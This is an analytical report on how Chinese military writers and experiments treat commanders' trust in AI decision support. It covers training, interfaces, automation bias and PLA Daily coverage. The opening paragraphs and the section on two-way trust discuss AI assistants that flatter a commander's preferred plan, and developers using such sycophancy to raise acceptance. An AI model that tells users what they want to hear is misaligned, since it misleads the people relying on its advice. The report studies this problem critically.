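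Developers also have to balance the penalties for wrong agreement and wrong disagreement. Suppose they penalise wrong agreement three times as heavily. The model then scores best by disagreeing with the commander unless it estimates a more than 75% chance that the commander is right. If its only information were that this commander is right 70% of the time, it would object to everything, and the commander would soon stop reading the objections.

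Kwik thinks design can never deal with sycophancy completely, so users need training too. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told CCTV News that current methods based on human feedback can reduce sycophancy but probably not eliminate it. Kwik wants officers and commanders to learn about the risk and avoid language known to trigger conformity. Tian similarly recommends asking neutral questions that don't presuppose an answer.

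An assistant needs to know the aim of an operation, but commanders can withhold their view of the facts, such as how well the enemy defends East Beach. An assistant that reads draft plans and earlier orders may still work out which beach they prefer.

Kwik therefore also considers tools and procedures to limit the damage when a sycophantic answer gets through. For example, a staff officer could open a new session, give the assistant the same files with any trace of the commander's preference removed, and say that the commander prefers West Beach. If the assistant now recommends West Beach, its earlier support for East Beach was very little evidence in that plan's favor. If it recommends East Beach both times, the stated preference probably didn't determine the recommendation, though errors in the files could still make it wrong.

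China Youth Daily suggests asking the model for the strongest argument against one's own view. That would probably put the digging at the top of the page. But a sycophantic model will produce a forceful objection to any beach on request, so the objection's force is little evidence that East Beach is a bad choice. The commander would do better to look for a fact in the objection that someone can check, and send a drone back to see who is digging.

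## What training and interface changes do Chinese authors propose?

In April 2025, PLA Daily proposed that operators practise spotting and overriding bad advice from AI, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (November 2025). The newspaper warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the data behind an AI system. It called for simulations that include deception and wargames that involve both humans and machines.

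This proposal targets overreliance. It is more useful than telling commanders to be careful, because an officer can fail the exercise.

### Practising on bad advice

An instructor could set the river crossing in a simulator and hide an enemy company on the north bank, where the drone pictures show nobody. The system recommends plan A at 0.87. Then a scout reports engine noise among the trees. A good commander notices that the report conflicts with the pictures, sends another drone and drops plan A. On the next run the scout sends the same report, but the noise comes from a farmer's tractor and plan A is the right choice. An officer who has only learned to reject the plan whenever a scout reports noise will fail this run.

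The score has to count good advice rejected as well as bad advice accepted. An officer who rejects everything catches every deception, so a score that counted only correct overrides might teach officers to ignore good advice. Defense One describes later commentary on "cognitive consistency" between operator and tool, in which Chinese writers want instructors to see when officers override a wrong algorithm, and why. Asking for reasons is a good idea, because an officer can reject a bad plan by luck.

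The same thing can happen if the exercise contains too much bad advice. Suppose something looks odd in 80% of the runs where the advice is bad and in 20% of the runs where it is good:

| Share of advice that is bad | Bad and odd | Good but odd | Chance that odd-looking advice is bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (exercise) | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 5% (headquarters) | 4% | 19% | 17% |

In the exercise, an officer does well by rejecting any advice that looks odd, but in the headquarters, the same habit rejects nearly five good plans for every bad one. Instructors could copy the real rate of bad plans, but then forty runs would contain only two, which isn't much practice. It would be better to keep the high rate, tell the officers about it, and train them to check odd-looking advice before rejecting it. A four-minute check is well worth the time when only 17% of the odd-looking plans in the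 headquarters are bad.

A simulator can also teach officers the system's mistakes. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes AI-enabled simulation as a way for the PLA to train forces that lack experience of war and to produce data for an eventual "command brain". FPRI likewise describes AI wargaming as China's substitute for combat experience. If the simulated enemy never shells bridges, officers will learn to expect bridges to survive. If the same assumption is built into the system, they will find its advice sensible. To avoid this, instructors could have someone who hasn't seen the training data play the enemy.

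"Cognitive consistency" carries a similar risk. It helps if officers understand how the tool reaches its answers, but if they just reach the same answers, their agreement is no longer a check on the tool. In December 2026, Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin proposed something like this in PLA Daily for dispersed combat units. They would load every unit with the same tactical knowledge before a battle, so that units which see different parts of the situation and can't communicate still reach similar judgements. That should help the units act together, but a deception that fools one would probably fool the rest.

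Another proposal is aimed at commanders who hesitate. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao wrote in PLA Daily in June 2026 that commanders can't wait for complete information and must practise deciding firmly while the situation is unclear. This would help an officer who rejects every plan because some fact is missing. However, the quickest way to look decisive is to approve the first plan on the screen, so the exercise would need some runs in which the right decision is to wait for the missing fact.

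### What units already practise

Defense One reports that a PLA Air Force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills in August 2023, and pilots had to tell them apart. It also describes a night exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, where the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units that weren't there. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed its fire at these false targets, and the firing revealed Blue's positions. Blue had lost more than half of its fire units by the time exercise control called a halt.

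These drills are related to what PLA Daily proposed, but they don't train commanders to judge AI advice. A drone pilot who sorts targets judges an object on a screen, while the commander at the river must judge a conclusion that software drew from many such objects. The Zhurihe exercise comes closer, because a side using AI acted on a false picture and suffered for it, but the account focuses on the Red commander's cleverness. For trust training, it would be more useful to know whether anyone on Blue's staff doubted the targets and what happened to those doubts.

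In October 2026 PLA Daily reported on a Rocket Force brigade that had used AI to upgrade its simulation system. Crews face an intelligent opposing force on screen while real troops carry out the orders at distant positions. In one session an unidentified aircraft approached at an altitude of 1,000 metres, and the commander ordered crews to jam it. Exercise control replied that the aircraft resisted jamming, and it closed from 5 kilometres to 1. The commander had to deal with an unexpected enemy capability, but all the information on the commander's own screen was accurate.

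The brigade used to score such sessions partly by impression. Its system now uses the data to show which squad reacted slowly and where coordination broke down. A month earlier, PLA Daily described an air force simulator that gives a fighter pilot data curves and a tactical assessment right after a difficult manoeuvre. Software that can time a squad could also log whether a commander opened the scout's report before approving plan A. But if it measures only speed, a commander who spends four minutes checking will look slow, and others will learn to approve plans faster.

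Better records would also help instructors, who could replay cases in which the system had been wrong instead of inventing them. According to Defense One, recent guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data, and these rules feed into training scenarios, reviews after exercises and performance scores. The rules resemble the data governance that Han, Dou and Wang called for.

AI opponents also exist as laboratory prototypes. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* describes an AI commander whose developers limited its memory to imitate a human's, so it loses some knowledge when the memory is full. An opponent with human weaknesses could be good to train against, but the AI commander's wargames ran without a human in the loop, so no officers trained in them.

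### What the commander would see

Chinese proposals for interface changes are less developed than those for training. The fullest comes from Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, who wrote in PLA Daily in November 2026 that intelligentized war turns decisions into a game of probabilities. They want systems to quickly list possible plans and estimate each one's chances and costs. They also want the situation map to show probability assessments and the system to estimate how likely the enemy is to take each of several actions.

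Showing probabilities could reduce both overreliance and unwarranted refusal. A commander who sees that plan A has a 55% chance of working knows to look for problems, and one who sees 95% has less reason to refuse. But this works only if the figures are accurate. Suppose the staff reviews old exercises and finds that only 35 of the 50 plans the system rated at about 90% worked. The true success rate was 70%, and showing 90% made overreliance worse, because an exact figure looks like a measurement. Zhang and Meng hope that thinking in probabilities will break commanders of the habit of blindly seeking certainty, but it could also make them too certain of the numbers.

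A list of plans lets the commander pick the most adaptable one. Zhang and Meng recommend this because they think the best plan changes too fast to be worth pursuing. If plan A scores 0.87 with the northern bridge standing and 0.10 without it, and plan B scores 0.74 either way, plan B is the better choice whenever the bridge has less than about an 83% chance of surviving. The list also gives a commander who distrusts plan A an alternative to ignoring the system altogether. But all the plans may share a mistake, such as the wrong position for the enemy's guns. A commander who picks plan B over plan A may then feel that they have exercised independent judgement, even though both plans contain the same error.

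Zhang and Meng want algorithms to assess how reliable and timely each piece of information is, remove the noise, and give the commander a cleaned and ranked intelligence product instead of masses of raw data. This is nearly the opposite of linking each conclusion to the evidence behind it. It should help commanders who would otherwise give up when faced with too many reports. But if twenty drone images show an empty riverbank and one scout reports infantry there, an algorithm could easily remove the scout's report as noise, and the commander would not know there was anything to check.

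*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, the review by Li Zhe and colleagues, comes closest to offering a remedy. They expect systems that combine human and machine judgement to provide a transparent, traceable path to each decision, which would also clarify who is accountable for what. For the river crossing, that path would have to include what the system discarded as well as what it used.

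A system could also prompt the commander to check. The Chinese support for this comes from civilian work. It consists of Wu and colleagues' "heuristic intervention" and a discussion of driving by the Beihang researchers Xie and Zhou, who want reminders that balance safety against the discomfort of being interrupted. Prompts target overreliance, but a commander who sees "Are you sure?" with every plan will soon answer yes automatically. If the prompt appears only with plans the system rates as doubtful, the commander may take its absence as a guarantee that a plan is sound.

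Sun and Li assume in their override rule that the commander can take back a task at once, but they don't describe a control for doing so. Li Zhe and colleagues describe a person watching the machine's feedback on a visual display and stepping in when it can't handle a task. This could reduce both overreliance and refusal to use the machine, since delegating is less frightening when it is easy to reverse. The danger is that a commander who knows they can step in will stop following the operation and understand very little of it when they have to take over. One of the driving systems in Li Zhe and colleagues' review has this problem, since handing control back to the driver fails more often when the driver is tired.

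Zhang Long, Zhu and Chen propose taking some of the re-planning away from the commander. Software would turn the commander's general intent into a list of tasks with hard limits, such as boundaries on movement and zones of radio silence. Units could adapt within those limits, but if a disruption passed a set threshold and could affect the whole mission, the system would make the related units adjust. The proposal mentions only this automatic adjustment, but the same threshold could also trigger an alert to the commander, who should probably review the plan at that point.

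### A machine that estimates its user's trust

Xie and Zhou go further and suggest that the machine should assess the person. They built their three-stage model of two-way trust from a review of 134 papers. Dispositional trust, which a person has before using the machine, depends on personality, culture and past experience. Perceived trust includes the person's judgement of how well the machine is performing and their sense of whether it trusts them. Dispositional and perceived trust then shape behavioural trust.

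The machine goes through the same stages. Its designers give it an initial assumption about users, it observes how a particular user behaves, and it then acts on that user's suggestions or rejects them. Xie and Zhou leave open whether a machine can really trust anyone. For their purposes, it only needs to rate a person's reliability and act accordingly.

Chinese authors also want the machine to estimate how much its user trusts it. Questionnaires are too slow to use during a task, so researchers measure how often people accept advice, how long they hesitate, how often they intervene and where they look. For example, a driver who is slow to take over from an automated car may trust it more than one who takes over quickly. Some studies of automated driving add heart signals, skin conductance or brain activity and train a model on the combined data.

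The same signals can have other causes. Xie and Zhou note that gaze and facial expression also reveal fatigue and mental workload, so a slow takeover could come from trust or from lack of sleep. In a headquarters, time pressure can make quick approvals similarly ambiguous. Suppose 20% of commanders approve plans without checking them, and 90% of these approve within thirty seconds, compared with 30% of the commanders who do check. A quick approval then raises the chance that the commander didn't check from 20% to 43%. In an emergency, when overreliance is most dangerous, perhaps 80% of the commanders who check also approve within thirty seconds. A quick approval then raises the chance only to 22%, which makes it almost useless for detecting overreliance.

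A more basic difficulty is that measuring a commander's trust in a system doesn't show whether that trust is excessive, which depends on whether the system's advice is right. A system that could identify a plan as bad wouldn't have recommended it. At best, it can combine its estimate of the commander's trust with an estimate of its own uncertainty. It could, for example, show contrary evidence to a commander who is quickly approving a doubtful plan, and show its record in similar cases to one who keeps rejecting well-supported plans.

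In principle this targets both failures, but Xie and Zhou describe a finding that when a machine refuses people's suggestions or instructions, they feel that it doesn't trust them and become less willing to use it. If the software rates a brigade commander as careless and shows the extra warnings, the commander may well switch it off. People also trust a machine more when they feel that it trusts their judgement, so a developer could use a form of sycophancy to raise acceptance without improving the advice.

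Xie and Zhou's examples come from driving and civil aviation. They cite figures attributing more than 75% of civil aviation accidents to human factors, with 41% of those involving poor handling of unexpected events, and they want the autopilot to monitor the pilot and step in when necessary. An AI system that took a decision away from a tired general would contradict what PLA Daily writes about keeping humans in the lead. They also say that much of the machine's side of the model still needs to be tested in experiments, including whether people will accept being scored by a machine. Their funding includes an aviation science grant, but the research is academic and may never have reached a PLA headquarters.

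### Dividing the judgement

Li Zhe and colleagues focus on how to divide judgement between humans and machines, and propose a framework with two layers. In the situational awareness layer, software gathers and combines data such as images, sound and text to analyse the situation. In the decision layer, the nature of the task determines who leads. Humans lead when a task is open-ended and very uncertain, machines lead when uncertainty is low, and the two collaborate when each has something the other lacks.

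Their review also sorts systems by the human's position:

| Position of the human | Who decides | A version at the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | The human, who also takes responsibility | The commander chooses from plans A, B and C |
| On the loop | Human and machine have equal authority, and the human can step in | The system routes the columns while the commander watches |
| Outside the loop | The machine, and the human can't step in | The system schedules fuel trucks by itself |

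"Equal authority" is hard to reconcile with Sun and Li's principle that humans lead, because if the commander and the system disagree about where to send the lead battalion, only one of the two choices can be followed.

Collaboration is more promising because it lets a commander accept part of the system's advice. Suppose the planner scores each plan by multiplying the chance that the battalion crosses on time by the chance that the enemy leaves the crossing alone. Plan A gets 0.95 × 0.92 ≈ 0.87, and plan B gets 0.80 × 0.92 ≈ 0.74. The commander accepts the timing estimates but not the 0.92, which comes from exercises in which nobody shelled the bridges. The commander instead estimates 0.6 for plan A's northern bridge and 0.9 for plan B's pontoon. Plan A's score falls to 0.57 and plan B's to 0.72, so plan B now leads.

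This addresses both failures, since the commander neither accepts the 0.87 uncritically nor discards the timings. But it helps only if the commander's understanding of the enemy is more accurate than the exercise data. A record of who changed which figure, and why, would at least let a superior or an instructor see afterwards if the commander had adjusted the figures just to make a favourite plan win.

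Someone also has to decide in advance which tasks are uncertain. The review gives resource allocation and production scheduling as typical work for machines. Routing a column of trucks looks similar, but it becomes uncertain if a river floods or the enemy interferes. Under the framework, the task would then have to pass from the machine to the commander during the operation.

In their review, Li Zhe and colleagues say their field is in its infancy. A fund for ocean defence technology helped pay for the work, and the review includes a prototype system for guiding aircraft onto a carrier. Yet all eight systems in its table of military applications come from American or British developers, so the review is poor evidence that PLA commanders have anything similar. It also covers a Chinese model from 2023 that combines battlefield intelligence with experts' rules to advise commanders. One of the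 weaknesses it lists for this model is that the human and machine parts work together less efficiently when the situation changes suddenly.

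## Do experiments show soldiers trusting AI too much or too little?

The Chinese proposals for training and interfaces are based on guesses about how officers treat AI advice. Two experiments from 2026 tested such guesses, one on Israeli military personnel and one on American cadets. Both reported more algorithm aversion than automation bias, but the results are less clear than they sound, and neither experiment involved Chinese officers.

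### Chinese experiments

A short search of the open web found no Chinese experiment on whether officers or military students follow AI advice on command decisions. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because many Chinese military journals are easiest to find through databases such as CNKI, and the PLA may not make such results public.

The closest study in the open literature is civilian. In *Research on Influence of System Credibility and Personality Traits* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues had 54 volunteers work with an AI system on a simulated emergency rescue. They set the system's credibility at three levels by changing what information people got about it. Higher credibility raised scores but also made people take longer to decide. The slower decisions contrast with the fear among PLA Daily's writers that trust makes commanders stop thinking, but the volunteers may simply have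 had more to read. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and higher scores alone don't show that people had learned to spot bad advice.

Other Chinese experiments address parts of this question. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance*, from Beijing Jiaotong University, compared four levels of automation failure and found that failures lowered operators' performance and trust and increased their workload. Xu, Yu and colleagues, in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, used an assistant that helps people assign unmanned vehicles. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, studied over-reliance and under-reliance directly, but their participants were predicting incomes.

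One study does come from a PLA university, the Air Force Engineering University. In *A study on design and multimodal evaluation of intuitive interfaces*, Qu, Chen and colleagues (2026) evaluated interfaces for crewed and uncrewed systems that operate together. The study is about interface design, but researchers who can do this could probably also run an experiment on reliance on AI.

### Israeli personnel and a copy of a targeting system

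*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and asked participants whether to approve strikes. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, written before the researchers had results, raised two possibilities. Soldiers might defer to AI because it seems objective, or they might prefer human analysts because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

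Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants in an experiment approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Neither this essay nor the study's abstract gives the size of the difference, and Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

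Comparing responses to human and AI advice can show whether soldiers hold back because the advice comes from a machine, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. The comparison alone can't show whether holding back was a mistake. If participants approved 60% of strikes recommended by a human and 50% of those recommended by an AI, when only 40% deserved approval, both groups would be approving too many, but the group with the AI would be closer to the correct rate. A soldier who approved every recommendation, whatever its source, would show no bias towards automation in this comparison.

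The same caution applies to the finding on explanations. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations, and Shereshevsky says that more detailed information closed the gap completely. The gap can close because people approve more strikes by the AI or fewer by humans, so a smaller gap doesn't establish that participants became better at telling sound targets from unsound ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which tested a different task, managing uninhabited vehicles, found that showing people more about the automation can improve their use of it but can also make them more inclined to agree with it. Telling people how confident the automation was did not make their use of it more accurate, which is discouraging for Zhang and Meng's plan to put probabilities on the commander's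 map.

### West Point cadets and aircraft silhouettes

The American experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), used a task with right answers. The researchers emailed 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1% of a course. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries that included urban adults in China.

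Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. After five practice rounds, everyone did five easy rounds and five hard ones. The error counts cover only easy rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the advice against the picture in those rounds.

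| Easy rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Adjusted chance of following advice, given that it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is higher than the second because it leaves out the rounds with correct advice, where automation bias couldn't occur.

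The 44.4% almost certainly overstates how often cadets turned down useful advice, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI repeated what the cadet had already said. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. Kahn and colleagues mention filtering for disagreement, but that would have left far fewer rounds. Without that filter, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as averse.

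A rough correction assumes that cadets did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, where they got 77% right, and that half the advice was correct. On these assumptions, correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer about 59 times, and cadets rejected it about 30 times. Wrong advice contradicted a right first answer about 199 times, and cadets followed it 20 times. They therefore rejected around half of the advice that could have helped them and followed a tenth of the advice that could have hurt them. The first figure is shaky because it rests on few cases and would fall quickly if cadets improved after practice. The evidence that cadets seldom follow bad advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reject good advice.

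Refusing the advice wasn't obviously wrong, either. The advice was right about half the time, and the cadets were right about 77% of the time. By the test that Taylor borrows from Okamura and Yamada, following such a system would have been over-trust. A cadet who ignored it would have done nearly as well as the cadets actually did. But nobody had told the cadets this, and some had heard that the system was extensively tested.

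The cadets also showed little sign of rejecting advice because a machine gave it. They changed their answers about equally often for the AI and the human analyst, but nearly twice as often when the researchers said the source was well tested. The West Point study therefore did not find the aversion to machines as such that the Israeli study found, although both use the same term.

### Did training make the difference?

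The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. But in the study's regression predicting who follows wrong advice, a person's background in AI makes no detectable difference once the regression accounts for whether the person is a cadet. Something else about cadets may protect them, such as selection, motivation or general military training.

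Skill at the task could be part of the reason. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The dates also matter, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after two and a half years in which anyone could see ChatGPT make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their reply seems right about the task but less convincing about attitudes, especially those of university-educated people under 25.

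Reported trust doesn't explain why the public was about twice as likely as cadets to follow wrong advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, cadets averaged 0.61 for trust in AI and the public 0.59. A PLA survey of officers' trust could therefore be a poor guide to how often they would follow wrong advice.

### Evidence of overtrust

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two older experiments that suggest people trust AI too much. Participants identified enemies and civilian allies, then heard a robot's random advice, and their accuracy fell by about 20%. Because the advice was random, rejecting it was never a bad policy, so the experiments could reveal overreliance but not aversion. The West Point advice was hardly more informative, but those researchers counted rejecting the correct half of it as a failing.

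The participants were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than of an enemy, which suggests that people resist AI advice more when following it would mean doing harm. That fits the Israeli finding about collateral damage.

A system's past reliability also affects how people treat it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People have no chance to become complacent in ten rounds with advice that is wrong half the time, but the commander Sun and Li worry about has seen thirty good plans in a row.

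Reports from Gaza also fit poorly with the Israeli experiment. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) discusses newspaper sources who alleged that humans acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, which recommended 37,000 people as targets. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

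If they are right, the rubber-stamping allegation and the experiment's findings could both be partly true. An operator may express wariness of AI in a survey and still approve targets quickly at work because a superior has decided the system is good enough. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment that tests people individually, with no superior present, would not detect this effect.

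Trusting a system too little can also kill people. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output, according to Kahn and colleagues.

### Would PLA commanders behave the same way?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) notes that Americans generally trust AI less than Chinese people do, which is one reason to expect more overreliance in China. But national attitudes are a poor basis for predicting what an officer will do with plan A, because the cadets and the public had almost the same trust scores and behaved differently.

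Rank and experience probably matter more. The cadets were students aged about 22. *Trust and automation bias* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared novices with experts in a French military setting, since experience may change how people choose between human and AI help. A confident brigade commander might reject more advice than a cadet, both good and bad, while a commander with the "five incapables" might reject less. In the robot experiments, people whose first answer was wrong were less confident and more willing to change it. If weak commanders react the same way, AI could correct them more easily but also mislead them more easily.

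An AI's apparent rank could also affect trust. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* bases the finding in its title on a test of 32 people, recruited through Facebook, who guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire with an AI teammate's help. If the finding held in the PLA, commanders would trust a system more when it was presented as a junior staff officer than as the voice of higher headquarters, though they might still obey the latter more.

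The tasks also differ. A soldier who distrusts a recommended strike can decline it, and people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. The commander at the river can't reject plan A without ordering plan B or explaining a day's delay, so aversion may well be weaker there than in the Israeli experiment.

The commander also has twenty minutes instead of ten seconds, which allows some checking if recommendations don't pile up. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. Reviewing each of those 50 for twenty minutes would take nearly 17 hours.

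The largest difference may be the penalty for contradicting an approved system. The cadets got their bonus points for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. A commander whose superiors have endorsed the system might suffer three times as much for a failure after rejecting its plan as for a failure after following it. If the commander thinks the system's plan has a 60% chance of failing, rejecting it makes sense for their career only if their own plan has less than a 20% chance of failing. If their own plan has a 30% chance, they would follow the system's plan despite believing it twice as likely to fail. The commander would be relying too much on the system because of the penalty, not because automation bias had distorted their judgement.

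Officers could also have the opposite incentive if superiors punish those who can't explain their decisions. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry that soldiers will take less care to prevent failures if they can blame a technological aide for them. Which of these applies in the PLA depends on how it treats officers after a failure, and experiments on foreigners can't show that.

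### What a PLA experiment would have to measure

A comparable PLA experiment would need serving officers, a command task such as the river crossing, and plans whose quality the researchers know in advance. It should record each officer's choice before the advice arrives, and count separately how often officers reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice. Giving some officers the same advice from a human staff officer would show whether officers object to the machine or to the plan.

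Such an experiment would also need to allow time for trust to build. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a genetic study that used a command-and-control task, has a useful sequence for this. Participants did 50 trials alone, 50 with advice that was always right, and then 200 with advice that was right 80% of the time. They could also verify recommendations, which let the researchers see who checked. *Robots in the moral loop* ran longer and had 62 military cadets work on command tasks with a human or robot assistant for three months.

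Neither 2026 experiment provides much evidence about errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system gives no warning. In a PLA version, researchers could include runs in which the system fails to mention the enemy company on the north bank, and count how many officers find it anyway. They could also add a trust questionnaire, but only to compare officers' answers with what they do. In *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, Cai, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested one such questionnaire on Chinese adults.

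Experiments with realistic error rates would take many more hours. To have an 80% chance of telling apart two groups that follow bad advice 8.3% and 18.2% of the time, researchers need roughly 180 pieces of bad advice per group, and more if the same officers judge several of them. At twenty minutes per decision, each group needs 360 decisions (120 hours) if half the advice is bad, but 3,600 decisions (1,200 hours) if only 5% is. Most researchers will choose to make half the advice bad, which gives officers far more reason to be suspicious than a good system would.

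The penalty for rejecting the system's advice is the hardest part to reproduce in an experiment. Researchers could tell half of the officers, chosen at random, that higher headquarters has approved the system and that they must justify every rejection in writing. If those officers follow more bad advice than the rest, fear of contradicting the system is a likely cause. But officers have nothing to fear from rejecting a plan if they believe the study is anonymous, and they may behave as they think their superiors want if they expect them to read the results.

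## What can Chinese military publications prove, and what do they leave out?

Without experiments on PLA officers, outsiders have to rely mostly on what the Chinese military publishes. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, searched the full text of more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly leave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine.

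### A promise that grew with its subject

Lim writes that PLA Daily repeats this message with increasing frequency, which is true. But the newspaper was also writing far more about AI:

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Affirm the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
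| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

If the share had stayed at 4.7%, PLA Daily would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025. The growth in AI coverage therefore accounts for 72 of the 108 extra articles, or two thirds. Articles that link AI to command are a fairer comparison, since an article about a drone's engine would not be expected to mention a commander's authority. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. If articles making the promise had also tripled, they would have risen from 45 to 135, only 18 short of the actual 2025 total. Six more in Lim's 2018 search results would have made their increase exactly threefold.

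The search could easily have missed six articles. Lim used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop", and nobody sorted the articles by hand. The search would miss a 2018 article that made the point in unusual words, and it might count a 2025 article that used a stock phrase to describe American policy. Lim therefore treats the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways.

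So the counts are poor evidence that the PLA has become more worried about machines taking over command. They are better evidence for another of Lim's claims, that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the promise of human control. PLA Daily still assigned final responsibility to humans on 3 December 2026, five months after Lim's data end.

Lim points out that nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorisation. The articles therefore show which position the institution has endorsed and declined to revise, but not what officers privately believe or what they do. A newspaper can repeat an instruction because its readers agree with it or because they keep ignoring it, and 153 articles a year would be consistent with either.

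Lim also finds that the articles defend human command in operational language, about commanders and the battlefield, well over 20 times as often as in the language of party control. Lim warns against concluding from this that the argument is purely professional, because an officer who defends the commander's authority is also defending the standing of the officer corps, whether against algorithms or against politicians. Officers therefore have an interest in saying that machines can't replace them, even when the claim is true.

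### Would China's leaders rather trust a machine?

In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of CSET read the PLA's interest in AI differently. They write that China's civilian and military leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. They think the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". If so, the leaders would want commanders to follow the systems' recommendations because they doubt the commanders' judgement.

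It is plausible that the PLA wants AI decision support to compensate for weak officers, given how long Chinese leaders have complained of the "five incapables". But there is much less evidence for this motive than for the purchases. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 procurement requests. Its summary states the motive as fact, but a later passage says only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in AI decision support for this reason, and the endnote cites an earlier *Foreign Affairs* essay by Bresnick rather than any of the requests.

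The 2026 essay also compares an American rule, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from trained personnel, with what the PLA might be tempted to do with its untrained personnel. The Chinese counterpart of that rule is the promise that Lim counted, and American officers might also be tempted to break their rule.

NBR raises a different motive, that PLA leaders could seek AI-enabled command to overcome potential disloyalty if corruption continues among senior officers. Leaders who think their officers are incompetent would want a system that gives the brigade commander good plans, with reasons a weak officer can follow. If they suspect disloyalty instead, they would care more about alerting Beijing whenever a brigade departs from the plan, and a system built for that might not need to explain anything to the commander.

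Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders' authority with AI, and suggests that the leadership is imposing this change against the military's stated position. That is hard to accept as it stands, because Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, and the commission's own newspaper is promising that machines won't make the decisions. Perhaps Xi doesn't intend to replace commanders' authority, or perhaps the editors are repeating a position that everyone can accept because it commits no one to anything.

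The two readings also conflict less than they seem to. A weak commander who chooses among three good plans gets help with a weakness and still makes the final decision. PLA Daily's formula, in which AI drafts the options and a human decides, allows this. The readings differ on what happens when such a commander wants to reject all three plans. Newspaper articles and procurement requests contain little about that situation.

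### What the PLA asked to buy

Procurement requests have one advantage over articles, because the PLA has to describe what it wants clearly enough for a company to build it. Probasco and colleagues studied requests from 2023 and 2024 that the PLA published openly, largely to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system.

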